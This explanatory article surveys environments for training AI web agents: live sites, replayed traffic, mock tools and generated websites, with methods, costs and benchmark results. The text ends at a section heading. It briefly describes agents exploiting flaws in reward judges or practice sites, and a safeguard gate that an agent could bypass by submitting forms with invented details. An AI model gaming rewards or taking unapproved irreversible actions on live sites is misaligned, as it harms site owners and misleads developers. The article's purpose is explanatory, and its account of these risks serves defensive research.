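# Simulated, replayed and mocked environments versus live systems for training AI agents

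## How agents learn by trial and error, and what can stand in for the real world

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next action. Agents browse websites, search for information, call software tools and operate computers. They learn much of this by practising. A developer gives a model thousands of tasks and adjusts it according to how its attempts turn out.

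An agent practises in an environment, which is whatever receives its actions and returns results. This can be a live system, meaning a real website, service or network that other people use and the developer does not control. It can also be a substitute that the developer runs, such as a recording of the website, a working copy of it, or a second language model that writes the replies. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives cost, safety and data privacy as reasons for practising on a substitute. But a substitute is only useful if the skills transfer, meaning that they carry over to the live system.

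### The training loop

Suppose the task is to buy a black electric kettle for under $40 on a shop's website. The agent receives the task and a first observation, such as a screenshot of the shop's front page. It writes its reasoning and then an action in a fixed format, such as a click at a point on the screen. Browser software carries out the click and returns a new observation, perhaps a page of search results. The agent sets a price filter, looks again, opens a product page, and continues until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

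*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a working example of this loop on live websites. Its agent had 13 actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. The action "done" ended the attempt and delivered the final answer. With each screenshot, the agent also received a line of text about what its last action had changed, such as whether a new page had opened. Without those lines, the trained agent did 5 to 8 percentage points worse on three tests.

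The agent never sees the whole environment. For example, the page doesn't show the shop's stock levels. The agent therefore has to choose each action based on what it has seen and done so far. Li and colleagues formalize an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of hidden states, actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward.

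Once the attempt ends, a reward check decides whether it succeeded. For the kettle task, a program could search the shop's order records for exactly one black kettle priced below $40, and return 1 if it is there and 0 if not. A developer who cannot see those records needs a less direct check. Yang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge each finished attempt from the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. Training software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the loop starts again with a slightly different agent.

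### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Developers often train an agent in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded successful attempts, typically produced by a stronger model. At each step of a recorded kettle purchase, the training software adjusts the weights to make the recorded action more probable given everything before it. The shop does not have to be running for this. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts, and actions from successful ones become more likely. This stage requires the shop, or a stand-in for it, to respond to every click.

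The two stages expose the model to different situations. A recording of a competent buyer contains few mistakes, so a model that has only imitated it has had little practice at recovering from errors such as filtering by the wrong colour. Li and colleagues likewise say that early errors accumulate when a model learns from any fixed dataset, because the data doesn't change in response to them.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of both stages on a model with 4 billion parameters, which initially completed 39.3% of tasks on average across three tests on live websites. Imitating 412 recorded attempts raised that to 52.0%, and RL then raised it to 68.4%. After RL, a version that had started by imitating about 1,900 less carefully selected attempts did worse than the one that had started with 412. The researchers also tried continuing with imitation instead of RL, training the model only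 on its own successful attempts. Its success rate eventually fell below 30%, while the RL run passed 50% on the same measure. These results come from one model and one training recipe, but they suggest that agents benefit from learning from their failures.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little until it is compared with the reward the agent usually gets. If the agent nearly always buys the right kettle, it has little to learn from another success. The training software therefore needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to make this estimate, and that network is typically about as large as the agent. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), working on mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method that takes less computation, called group relative policy optimisation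 (GRPO). They had the model answer each question 64 times and used the average reward of that group of answers as the baseline. When researchers apply GRPO to agents, each member of the group is a whole attempt at the task.

The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

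If the agent tries the kettle task eight times and succeeds twice, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an Apple system for operating phones, desktops and websites, skips the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.

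Training then multiplies the advantage by a ratio for each piece of the agent's output. This ratio is the piece's probability under the model now in training divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. Yang and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 so that one batch of attempts cannot change the model very much.

An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If it succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts in about 85% of groups, and the computation spent on those groups is wasted. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups are mixed, containing both successes and failures. Gao and colleagues therefore favour tasks that the agent completes about half the time. Yang and colleagues discard the uniform groups and keep collecting until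 they have 48 mixed ones.

The credit is also crude, because every action in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73, including a pointless detour through the customer reviews. The detour's positive and negative credit roughly cancels only over many attempts, as it turns up about as often in failures as in successes. This is a large part of why RL needs so many attempts. Gao and colleagues use 512 attempts for each update, in 64 groups of eight. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts on roughly 2,200 tasks, or about 25 per task.

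All the attempts in a group also have to start from the same state. If the shop has only one suitable kettle left, the agent might buy it on the first attempt and find it sold out on the other seven. GRPO would then give the first attempt +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, even if the agent had behaved equally well in all eight.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, describes a related case in which eight attempts all succeed but a grading error marks one as a failure. That attempt gets −2.47 and the others get +0.35. If errors strike 10% of successes independently, 57% of all-correct groups of eight will contain a spurious difference like this. Sakib tried to remove such differences by giving every attempt in a group the same random faults. In a simulated back office with unreliable tools, this raised a small agent's final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three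 pairs of runs, but it did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning. When the faults were grading errors, it made almost no difference. The distortion is therefore certain, but the gain from removing it looks modest so far, and only a developer who controls the environment's randomness can remove it this way.

### What an environment has to provide

Training of this kind needs four things: realistic responses, resets, a reliable reward check, and speed with many attempts running in parallel.

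The environment's responses have to be realistic because the agent learns whatever works in training. If a practice shop accepts orders without a delivery address, the agent may well learn to leave the address out.

A reset returns the environment to a known starting state before the next attempt, with the cart empty and the kettles back in stock. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider real websites unsuitable for RL, partly because logins, request limits and changing content stop a developer from setting them up, inspecting them or resetting them. This objection holds for purchases but is too strong as a general rule. Yang and colleagues did train on live sites, and a task that only looks up information leaves little to undo.

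RL researchers have argued about whether resets are fair. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), Nan Jiang describes the dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge by returning the game to earlier states. Some called this cheating. Jiang argues that resets are valid when an accurate simulator of the real problem exists, but not when the agent will have to learn in the real system.

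Attempts at the same task need consistent replies as well as a common starting state. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, point out that when a language model simulates the tools, the same call can get different answers in different attempts, and the resulting updates can make the same action more likely in one case and less likely in another. They kept a list of earlier calls and answers for each task, and had the model reuse the stored answer whenever an equivalent call came up.

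The reward check has to be right because RL optimises for whatever it measures. When Yang and colleagues used a smaller off-the-shelf model as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training but completed substantially fewer tasks in testing. A program that inspects the final state of the shop avoids a judging model's errors, but somebody has to write it. Wang and colleagues define each training item as a task, a starting state and a reward check, and estimate that making one by hand takes hours of expert work. They used coding agents to produce 32,112.

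A single action in a graphical interface typically takes seconds, according to Gao and colleagues, so developers run many copies of the environment in parallel. Gao's team ran more than 200 virtual desktops at once, each with 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory. The parallel attempts must not interfere with one another, or one agent's purchase could leave an item out of stock for another. Wang and colleagues avoid this by confining every change to the session in which it happened.

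### From live systems to invented ones

On a live system, the agent's click on the "Buy" button reaches the shop's own servers. In replay, the response to the click comes from a stored recording of real web traffic, so the pages are real but the agent can visit only those that were recorded. A replica is a working copy of the shop, with its own code and database, that the developer runs and can reset. A mock tool has no pages. It accepts the same calls as the shop's ordering interface and returns invented or stored answers. In a model-played environment, a language model writes the response to each action, and no shop software runs.

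Along this range, the developer generally gains control while the environment becomes less like the real shop. The ranking is not strict, because a replay shows the real page but can't respond to a click that nobody recorded, while a replica full of invented products can.

Researchers also disagree about which compromise is best. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnvFactory* that real services are costly at scale and that network delays destabilise training, while language models that simulate tools tend to make things up. They prefer environments that run on code, which is what they build. Lyu and colleagues agree that real services are costly and unstable, but chose tools simulated by language models and added a fix for their inconsistency.

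Most systems mix several kinds of stand-in for the real world. Gao and colleagues used virtual desktops, phone emulators, replayed web traffic, generated websites and a simulator with more than 500 tools. Wang and colleagues combined 94 imitation web applications with 16 desktop programs.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a substitute resembles the real system, and the word covers three things. One is fidelity of appearance, which is whether the kettle's page looks like a real shop's page. This matters a great deal for an agent that works from screenshots, but not at all for one that calls an ordering tool.

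Fidelity of behaviour is whether the shop responds as a real one would, including when it loads slowly, runs out of stock or fails halfway through a payment. Substitutes are often tidier than the real thing. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes automatically built training environments as often idealised, while real ones are imperfect. *FutureWorld* (2026) criticises two well-known substitutes, the simulated shop WebShop and the collection of website copies WebArena, for being closed and static. An agent that practises in them never meets a world that changes on its own.

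Fidelity of consequences is whether an action affects anyone outside the environment. A purchase on the live shop charges a card and sends out a kettle, while the same purchase on a replica adds a row to a database that the developer will soon erase. Developers usually want low fidelity here. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists safe exploration among the benefits of simulation where real side effects would be unacceptable. The three kinds of fidelity are not fully independent, though. Some of what happens on a real shop, such as a bank's fraud check or a seller's reply to a complaint, happens only because purchases have consequences, and a substitute has to imitate it or leave it out.

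How closely a simulation must match the real system depends on how the developer will use it. Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin", which trains an agent that will go on to work in the real system, from a "vibe simulator", a crude model used only to test the training method before anyone tries it for real. A digital twin has to be a near replica, while a vibe simulator only has to capture the essentials because the developer discards its agent. The substitutes for websites and tools are mostly used to train agents for real use, often with much less fidelity than a digital twin requires. Li and colleagues found that methods for judging an environment's fidelity remain under-researched, although methods for checking whether it works correctly are well developed.

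## Training on live websites

Live websites are the most realistic training environment, but developers have the least control over them. OpenWebRL (Yang et al., released in June 2026) still trained its 4-billion-parameter agent on live sites.

### How a live run works

The researchers drew their tasks from a public pool of 292,000 and discarded more than 99% of them. They removed near-duplicates, tasks that overlapped with the tests, and tasks on obscure or unstable websites. This filtering excluded many of the websites that would have caused the most trouble during training.

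During training, 80 to 100 browsers ran at once. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated container with one processor core and 4 GB of memory, so a crash or leftover cookie in one attempt could not affect another. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, describe the service that supplied the sandboxes, which ran 1,000 at once in a stress test without a failure. They estimate that 128 sandboxes, each with twice the processors and memory, would cost $673 for 240 hours on spare cloud capacity, or about two cents per sandbox per hour, compared with about $7,100 from two commercial providers.

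Live pages often load slowly or not at all. Yang and colleagues had their software retry the opening page several times, wait up to 45 seconds for each browser step, and abandon an attempt after ten minutes. The software also recorded why each attempt ended. Some attempts ended because of the agent, such as when it ran out of steps or repeatedly wrote actions in the wrong format. Others ended because of a problem with the website or the developer's own machines, such as a page that never loaded or a sandbox that crashed. The software could leave these attempts out of the training update so that the agent was not penalised for a network fault. It could also blacklist websites that repeatedly failed to load or blocked automated browsers.

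GPT-4.1 judged only the attempts in which the agent declared itself finished and gave an answer. Other attempts automatically scored zero, or −1 if they ended in repeated format errors. A typical run still needed 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. To avoid this cost, the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. Its verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 other attempts. An agent trained with the new judge averaged 68.3% across three live tests, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as judge. The main training run took about 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

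These are the agent's success rates on each test:

| Live test | Tasks | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 595, on 15 popular websites | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300, on 136 websites | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepShop | 150, all shopping | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% |

The recorded attempts came from a model with 235 billion parameters, which averaged 62.3% on the same tests. The small agent outscored the model it had imitated, so RL on live sites taught it something the recordings did not contain. These scores depend on a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Without it, websites would have blocked the agent more often.

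### What more websites add

OpenWebRL took its tasks from *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), which has 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. WebGym's test was stricter than OpenWebRL's in one respect, because each of its 1,167 tasks was on a different website and none of those websites appeared in training. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on this test. GPT-5, working from marked-up screenshots, scored 29.8% on a sample of it.

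The researchers then looked at where the improvement came from. When they removed half of the subject areas from the pool, the agent's best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. About 150,000 tasks remained, far more than the agent could attempt in that run, so the loss came from reduced variety, not from a shortage of tasks. Sampling evenly from the whole pool, instead of favouring harder tasks, raised the best score to 38.2%. The largest single gain, a further 4.7 points, came from cutting the number of steps allowed per attempt by a third.

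Training was not always stable. When Bai and colleagues favoured harder tasks, which were relatively scarce in the pool, success on the test began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. They blame overfitting, since their method trained the agent only on its own successes and the same tasks kept recurring. Overfitting might also explain why the same kind of training collapsed when Yang and colleagues tried it on their much smaller set of tasks. Bai and colleagues suggest either a better training objective or a larger supply of distinct tasks. OpenWebRL relied on the first and WebGym on the second. However, most of the WebGym comparisons rest on single runs, and two runs of the same recipe could differ widely until about 24,000 attempts.

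### How live websites interfere with learning

Pages change between visits. A shop's home page may show different products each time, so the same actions can have different results. This weakens the comparison GRPO relies on, because the attempts in a group no longer face quite the same problem.

Tasks expire over months. One WebVoyager task asks for flights from Lisbon to Singapore on March 15, 2024, which no airline now sells. If all attempts at such a task fail, they are wasted. A lenient judge that accepted flights on another date would do more damage, because the agent would learn to ignore dates.

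*WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) measured how common these problems are. Bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to websites had left 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. In a comparison of three agents on Online-Mind2Web, all three made a valid attempt on only 139 of the 300 tasks. These figures describe tests, and a training pool filtered for stable websites should do better. The blocking rate probably also depends on the browser and network. The team builds replicas of websites, so it had a reason to look for faults in the live ones.

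Yang and colleagues had no such reason, but they found much the same. They reviewed 100 failed attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, made without the CAPTCHA-solving service, and attributed 51 to blocked access or faulty pages, 27 to the agent's reasoning or knowledge, 13 to errors such as clicking the wrong element, and 9 to unclear tasks or mistaken judging.

Blocking distorts learning most when it affects only some of the attempts in a group, because it then acts like a grading error. In OpenWebRL's groups of five, a CAPTCHA that stopped one of five equally good attempts would give that attempt an advantage of −2 and each of the others +0.5. Software can easily detect a page that never loaded, but a CAPTCHA page loads normally, so the failure is harder to distinguish from one the agent caused.

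Websites also blocked the agent more as training went on. Bai and colleagues found that some websites block frequent requests from the same server. They used GPT-4o to identify the websites that were blocking the agent, and avoided those sites from then on. This keeps a run going, but the agent increasingly practises on websites that don't block bots.

Slow responses limit how much practice the agent gets. In a simple system, all the browsers advance together, so the fast ones wait for the slowest at every step. Bai and colleagues let each browser proceed independently. This cut the time for 1,800 attempts on 64 processors from 264 minutes to 49.

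A developer can also save time by stopping attempts early, but stopping them too early can make the agent worse. The tighter limit helped WebGym's agent, possibly because it favoured direct routes over long recoveries. Yang and colleagues, however, found that training with a limit of 10 steps left their agent more than 6 points worse on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop than training with a limit of 15 steps followed by a limit of 30.

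Resetting the browser does not undo what an agent has done on a live website, such as placing an order or creating an account. Live training therefore focuses heavily on finding information, even though many of the tasks people want agents to do involve changing something.

The developer also cannot see the website's database, so the judge has to rely on what appeared on the screen. This is often enough. In one OpenWebRL attempt, the agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to a given US zip code, and it named one in Quincy, Washington. The screenshots showed that the search had been centred on Quincy throughout, rather than on the given zip code, so the judge rejected the answer. But a few screenshots cannot show whether the website stored a form correctly, or whether a cheaper product was on a page that the agent never opened.

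Bai and colleagues gave the judge a written list of criteria for each task to make its verdicts more reliable. They tested three judging models on 80 attempts that people had also judged, and the criteria made all three more accurate. The criteria also made GPT-4o stricter, so it rejected more genuine successes. The researchers accepted this because they thought rejecting a success would harm training less than accepting a failure.

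### Actions that live training has to rule out

RL depends on the agent making mistakes, and on a live website some mistakes affect other people. An agent that learned to buy goods the way OpenWebRL's agent learned to search would place thousands of orders, many for the wrong item. Practising other tasks would take rooms and seats from real customers, send strangers unwanted messages, and create fake accounts.

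Agents use other people's resources even when they only look things up. OpenWebRL's 54,000 attempts took around ten steps each, or roughly half a million steps in total, on websites that its developers did not own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this load and say they limited the rate of requests. Some websites also have policies that restrict bots regardless of what they do.

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard to stop riskier actions. Fara-1.5 is a family of web agents from Microsoft that learn by imitation. A stronger agent, built on GPT-5.4, attempts tasks on live websites, and the smaller models learn from its successful attempts. The stronger agent is instructed not to create accounts, post on forums or do anything else irreversible. When it needs a missing detail, it asks a simulated user, which is another language model.

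The gate is a further language model that reads each question before the simulated user can answer. It lets through questions about filtering, sorting or choosing between options. It stops the attempt if the question concerns any of the following:

- registering an account or logging in
- paying, or taking the final step of a booking
- sending a message or posting in public
- changing a subscription or other real data
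- handing over sensitive identity details

The agent gets an answer if it asks which colour of kettle the user prefers, but if it asks for a card number, the software ends the attempt and discards the recording. The software also saves the gate's decision and reasoning so the team can adjust the boundary later.

This gate checks only the agent's questions, not its clicks. That covers most purchases and logins, because the agent doesn't have a card number or password and has to ask for one. It is weaker against something like a contact form, which an agent could fill in with invented details and submit without asking anyone. The agent's instructions forbid this, and a later check rejects recordings in which it took an irreversible step without approval. But that check runs after the form has been submitted, so it only keeps the behaviour out of the training data.

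The gate also removes the end of many tasks. Awadallah and colleagues write that an agent trained on data from the open web never sees what a successful login looks like, how a shop confirms a purchase or how a message is sent. It can learn how to reach the checkout, but not what to do if the payment page rejects an address.

The usual live tests reveal little of this gap because they mostly avoid the same actions. *WebHarbor* reports that none of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks requires a login, and that only one of WebVoyager's original 643 tasks tells the agent to sign in. It also tested OpenWebRL's agent on 226 tasks from WebArena, where agents can safely change stored data. The agent completed 26.1% of them after imitation but only 20.4% after RL on live websites. Its large gains on live tests did not carry over to WebArena, though the difference is about 13 tasks and WebArena differs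 from the live web in other ways too.

### What only the live web offers

The first advantage of live websites is breadth. WebGym's pool covers 127,645 websites, while 57 *WebHarbor* contributors needed about five months to build 153 replicas. WebGym's results dropped when half the subject areas were missing, which suggests that breadth is valuable. But developers use much less of this breadth than the totals imply. Twenty websites account for about half of WebGym's tasks, and OpenWebRL trained on 704 websites.

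Live websites also show current prices, timetables and page designs, while a copy starts to go out of date as soon as someone makes it. Similarly, a live search engine can return an article published the same morning.

Live websites also fail in ways that nobody designed. They interrupt the agent with pop-ups, redirect it, drop its connection or replace what it typed. OpenWebRL's agent seems to have adapted to some of these problems. During RL, the share of steps in which its reasoning mentioned a CAPTCHA, a refused page or a similar obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, while its average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Yang and colleagues counted these mentions by searching for fixed phrases, so the figures can't show how often noticing an obstacle helped the agent get round it.

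Replicas only partly reproduce the irregularities of live websites. *WebHarbor* reports that its replicas cannot fully capture changing content, personalised pages, access restrictions or dependence on outside services, and that they only approximate features such as interactive maps. But agents may not need to train on these things to cope with them, since an agent trained on WebHarbor's replicas outscored OpenWebRL's agent on two live tests.

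## Recording web traffic and playing it back

During replay, software answers the agent's requests from a recording of real web traffic. This avoids many of the problems of live websites, because the agent's actions never reach the website and each attempt starts from the same pages.

### How replay works

A browser loads a web page in pieces. When an agent opens a shop's search page, the browser requests the page and then its images, scripts and list of products. Each request has an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to send data, such as a completed form.

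During recording, the software saves each response under a key built from the request. During replay, it intercepts each outgoing request on the machine, builds a key the same way and looks for a match. If it finds one, the browser receives the saved response and draws the page as if the live site had sent it. *Mock APIs*, a documentation page for the browser-control tool Playwright, describes a strict version of this lookup, in which the address, the method and any POST data must match exactly. If nothing matches, the request fails.

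*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) was an early application of this technique to web agents. The researchers had crowdworkers write questions and answer them on real websites with a keyboard and mouse, and saved the traffic. This gave them an offline approximation of each website that stayed the same when the real one changed. They trained agents on these approximations through imitation and RL, though the tasks were simple.

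### Recording websites automatically

*WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project, extended replay to thousands of websites. An agent with 32 billion parameters first carries out a task on a website while Playwright records all the traffic. The software then plays the session back and lists the requests that have no match in the stored traffic.

Many requests fail to match because part of them changes on every visit. Common examples are timestamps and session tokens, the codes a website uses to recognise a visitor. The software compares each unmatched request with similar recorded ones to find the parts that changed. It then produces rules for that website that leave those parts out of the key. It also generates fake responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as reports to an analytics service. Finally, it replays the session with the network cut off to check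 that the rules work.

For example, suppose the recording of a shop contains this request:

`GET /search?q=kettle&max=40&t=1778490000&session=a81f`

A week later, an agent in training makes the same search, and its browser sends this:

`GET /search?q=kettle&max=40&t=1779094800&session=c3d2`

The search term and price limit match, but the time and session token differ, so a strict lookup fails and the page shows no kettles. Once a rule drops `t` and `session`, both requests have the key `GET /search?q=kettle&max=40`, and the browser gets the recorded results.

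A rule can also drop too much. If this one dropped `max` as well, a search for kettles under $60 would return the recorded results for kettles under $40. The agent would learn from a price filter that doesn't work, and no error would alert the developer. An example rule in pywb's *Fuzzy Match Rules*, the documentation for a program that replays web archives, has this risk because it matches requests on one identifier and ignores every other parameter. Kar and colleagues reduce the risk by trying close matches before looser ones. But their check with the network cut off is unlikely to catch every loose rule, because it tests only one session's route through the website.

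Some websites are harder to record because the address does little to identify the request. According to *fuzzy matching* (2020), a blog post about web archiving, Facebook's pages send most of their requests to a single address and put the details in the POST data. The page's scripts generate that data afresh each time, so the software needs rules for which differences matter. Those rules can stop working when Facebook changes its code. A finished recording avoids that problem because it preserves the old scripts along with the responses, but the next recording may need new rules.

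*Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) points out that scripts can also behave differently on replay because they read the clock or generate random numbers. A travel website might read today's date and request today's fares, which an old recording doesn't contain. Dropping the date from the key would produce a match, but the page would show old fares under today's date.

### Requests that nobody recorded

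A replayed page's scripts still run in the agent's browser, so a menu can open or a calendar can move to the next month without sending any request. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build short tasks on recordings of 29 real websites, such as choosing a date, setting a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. If the agent needs a page that is not in the recording, it gets an error. The researchers also found that websites that block bots often cannot be recorded, so replay does not fully avoid the blocking that disrupts live training.

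Even a nearly complete recording can often lack a response that an agent requests. Suppose an agent sends 40 requests during an attempt, and each has a 98% chance of being in the recording. The chance that all 40 are there is 0.98^40, or about 45%. For 90% of attempts to have no missing responses, the recording would need to cover about 99.7% of requests. This calculation treats the requests as independent, but they aren't, because an agent that repeats the recorded route may find every response, while one that takes another route may find almost none. Some missing responses are also harmless, such as those for advertisements.

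Training can penalise an agent for a sensible choice if the recording lacks the response it needs. If the agent that made the recording found the cheapest kettle by sorting the results, an agent in training that uses the price filter instead may get an error. The filter works in the real shop, but counting this attempt as a failure would make the agent less likely to use it.

Kar and colleagues partly guard against this. Their judge, GPT-4o, labels each attempt as correct, incorrect or a website failure, and the software discards website failures from the training update. The judge may use that label only if the agent was making reasonable progress before the page failed. If the judge applies it, the agent receives neither a penalty nor a reward for using the filter, so training still favours routes close to the recorded one.

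New searches replay badly because the key used to look up recorded responses includes the search term. A recording of a search for "electric kettle" has no response for "black kettle". Matching requests without the search term would return the same products for every search. A local search engine over stored text, by contrast, can handle new queries.

Logins have a similar problem. A website often issues a new token with its login form, which must be sent back with the password. A rule for matching requests to recorded responses can safely ignore the token, but if it also ignores the password, any password will work. If the rule includes the password, a wrong one gets no response instead of the website's usual warning, unless someone also recorded a failed login.

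Purchases are harder still, because the correct response depends on what the agent has already done. A request for the cart page should return an empty cart before the agent adds a kettle and a cart with one kettle afterwards. The two requests can be identical, so the request alone doesn't determine which recorded response to return. Returning the responses in their recorded order works only if the agent acts in the same order. Someone would also have to make a real purchase to record the confirmation page.

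Kar and colleagues accept that tasks of this kind are hard to obtain from recordings. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise say that replay faithfully reproduces what was recorded but limits what an agent can do. They rebuild websites as working copies instead.

### Keeping only the sessions that worked

Kar and colleagues took their tasks from a public collection covering 146,000 websites. They kept a recording only if the agent had completed its task with the network cut off, which left 15,600 environments. Every remaining task therefore has at least one solution, and training wastes no time on websites that never load or flights that no longer exist.

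But it also makes the collection easier and tidier than the web. The collection excludes tasks that were too difficult for the recording agent, as well as websites that blocked the agent or that the software could not replay. Websites with constantly changing content are probably among the most likely to be excluded.

The remaining recordings are of successful attempts, so they may lack the pages an agent would reach after a mistake. This weakens one of the main advantages of RL, which is that agents can practice recovering from mistakes. For example, an agent that opens the wrong product category in a replay may get an error page, whereas the real shop would have shown it the wrong products and a way back.

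The same filter may also leave agents less to learn from RL. Before RL, Kar's agents imitated successful attempts by the same 32-billion-parameter model on tasks from the same collection. The recorded environments therefore favour tasks that this model could already solve. The researchers did not test how much this mattered.

### Generating websites instead

The other half of Weblica is a collection of invented websites. Kar and colleagues built it to provide what is hard to provide with recordings, especially tasks that change stored information.

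The researchers began by listing the skills that web tasks require. They had the 32-billion-parameter agent attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, one of the live tests described earlier. GPT-5.2 then examined screenshots from the successful and failed attempts and identified skills such as opening a dropdown menu or moving between tabs. The researchers combined the resulting 19,721 narrow skills into 144 broader groups.

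Next, they gave a coding agent, Claude Code, a skill to cover, a subject and a visual style. There were 1,160 subjects, including banking and yoga studios, and 961 styles. Without this variety, the generated websites looked much alike and covered similar content. An image model supplied pictures, while Claude Code wrote each website's pages and scripts, then took screenshots and made corrections until the website and its tasks worked.

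The finished websites save changes in localStorage, a small store inside the browser, instead of a server-side database. An item therefore stays in the cart when the agent moves to another page. This is enough for many tasks that replay can't support. On one website, the agent had to search a list of medications, clear the search, and add a new drug with its dose and frequency. In another task, it had to change a motorcycle racer's number and team name and save the profile.

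The collection contains 2,810 websites. The researchers used 2,560 of them for training, with 44,227 tasks, and kept 250 for testing.

### Which kind of practice transferred better

Kar and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter agent only on recorded websites and another only on generated ones, then tested both on the live web. WebTailBench is a test of less common web tasks.

| Live test | Before training | Trained on recorded sites | Trained on generated sites |
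|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

Training on recorded sites raised the average score by 8.9 percentage points, and training on generated sites raised it by 10.8. Part of each gain probably came from the imitation stage, although the researchers found that adding RL helped more than imitation alone.

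The generated sites clearly lead on two tests. On DeepShop, the recorded sites lead by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, since the score of the agent trained on generated sites had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three repetitions.

The researchers used Online-Mind2Web's tasks to choose which skills the generated websites should cover. The agent did not train on the test's websites, but practising those skills could account for part of its 3.9-point lead on the test. This is a weaker explanation for the 3.3-point lead on WebTailBench, which the researchers did not use to choose the skills.

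The more likely general explanation is that the agent could take any route, make mistakes and change stored information on the generated sites, while the recorded pages looked real but often couldn't respond. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two collections also had different tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that training on generated pages can transfer to real ones. They trained agents with RL on 1,059 tasks on generated pages, then tested them on recordings of real websites. A 72-billion-parameter agent improved from 48.3% to 52.3% on the main test. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved only from 27.3% to 29.2%, and it did not improve on a smaller set of 60 real-website tasks. The smaller agent gained 7.5 points on generated pages it had not trained on, so gains on generated pages do not reliably predict gains on real ones.

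In Weblica, Kar and colleagues tried several mixtures of recorded and generated sites and found no further improvement. When Gao and colleagues later built Apple's more general agent, they took all 10,000 of its web tasks for RL from generated sites.

Neither half of Weblica matched the gains that Yang and colleagues achieved on live websites. The smaller agent from Yang's team improved by 35 points on Online-Mind2Web, while Weblica's best 8-billion-parameter agent improved by 10.6. But Yang's team also trained its agent to imitate a much larger model and used a paid service to solve CAPTCHAs, so the difference does not show how much the live websites contributed.

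### Why faster pages saved only some of the time

Generated websites also respond quickly. Kar and colleagues report that the time from an action to the next screenshot fell from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds. Hosting the websites locally removed the network delay, and the software skipped animations. Whole training runs, however, became only 30 to 40% faster.

Faster pages reduce only the time spent in the browser. The agent still has to process each screenshot and write its reasoning, the judge has to assess the attempt, and the training software has to update the model.

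If a run takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of waiting for browsers, making the browsers ten times as fast cuts the waiting to 3 hours and the whole run to 73. The run is then about 37% faster, meaning it completes 37% more attempts per hour. Even if pages responded instantly, the other 70 hours would remain, so the run could be at most 43% faster. Read this way, Kar's figures imply that waiting for browsers originally took up roughly a quarter to a third of the total time.

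The share was this small largely because many browsers can run at once. Each training step involved 1,024 attempts of up to 25 actions, or up to 25,600 actions in total. That many actions would take more than ten hours if they ran one after another at 1.5 seconds each. With local websites, the full step took about 28 minutes on eight Nvidia B200 chips, and the reported speed-up implies that it would have taken less than 40 minutes at the old browser speed.

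Kar and colleagues report these timings only for the generated sites. Recorded sites also run locally, so they should avoid the same network delays, but their scripts come from real websites and may take longer to run.

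## Working copies of websites

A replica is a working copy of a website, run by a developer. It avoids the main limits of a recording because it can respond properly to new searches, mistyped passwords and purchases. However, somebody has to build it.

### From hand-built sites to generated copies

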